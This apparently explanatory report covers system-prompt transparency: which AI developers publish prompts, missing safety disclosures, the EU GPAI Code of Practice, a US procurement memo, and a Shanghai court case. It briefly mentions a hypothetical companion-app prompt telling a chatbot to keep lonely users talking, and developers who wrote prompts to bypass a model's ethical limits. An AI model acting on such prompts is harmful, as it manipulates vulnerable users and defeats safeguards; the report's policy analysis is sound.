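Few companies let outsiders read their prompts. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine large developers up to June 2026, found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their current products. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, with a log of changes, but it leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. xAI had last updated its collection in December 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai published none.

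Test results are often missing too. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the developers of 25 of 30 AI agents disclosed no internal safety results, and that 23 of the agents had no published data from outside testing.

In the European Union, some system prompts go to a regulator. The European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Under its safety chapter, developers promise to send the EU's AI Office a description of how they intend a model to behave, including "the system prompt", but they do not have to publish it. The chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which come from a small number of the most advanced developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the whole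 code, xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has declined to sign.

A developer may use one model in several products with different prompts, and the EU's GPAI Code of Practice doesn't specify which prompt it means. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that the code covers the prompts for all of the developer's own products that use the model. Prompts written by other companies that build on the model are probably outside its scope. The maker of a companion app that runs on another company's model could instruct the chatbot to keep lonely users talking, and the AI Office would probably never receive that instruction.

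Chan also suggests ways to check that developers are using the prompts they submitted. The AI Office could ask developers whether the prompts are up to date, compare them with leaked copies, and request evidence of controls against unauthorised changes. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can choose another way to comply with the AI Act. However, since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information and access to models.

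The White House memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) requires new federal contracts for language models to include terms on compliance with the administration's principles for unbiased AI. Agencies must obtain enough information to judge whether a model complies, but GovExec (2025) reports that they should avoid forcing sellers to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists documents that agencies must request, including an acceptable use policy and summaries of the model's training, risks and test scores. These documents could help government buyers, but the rules do not give the public a right to read a product's system prompt.

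Developers can also face punishment for the prompts they write. Lin and colleagues cite a case in which a Shanghai court imprisoned two developers of an AI companion app after finding that they had written system prompts to bypass the model's ethical limits and produce prohibited content for profit.
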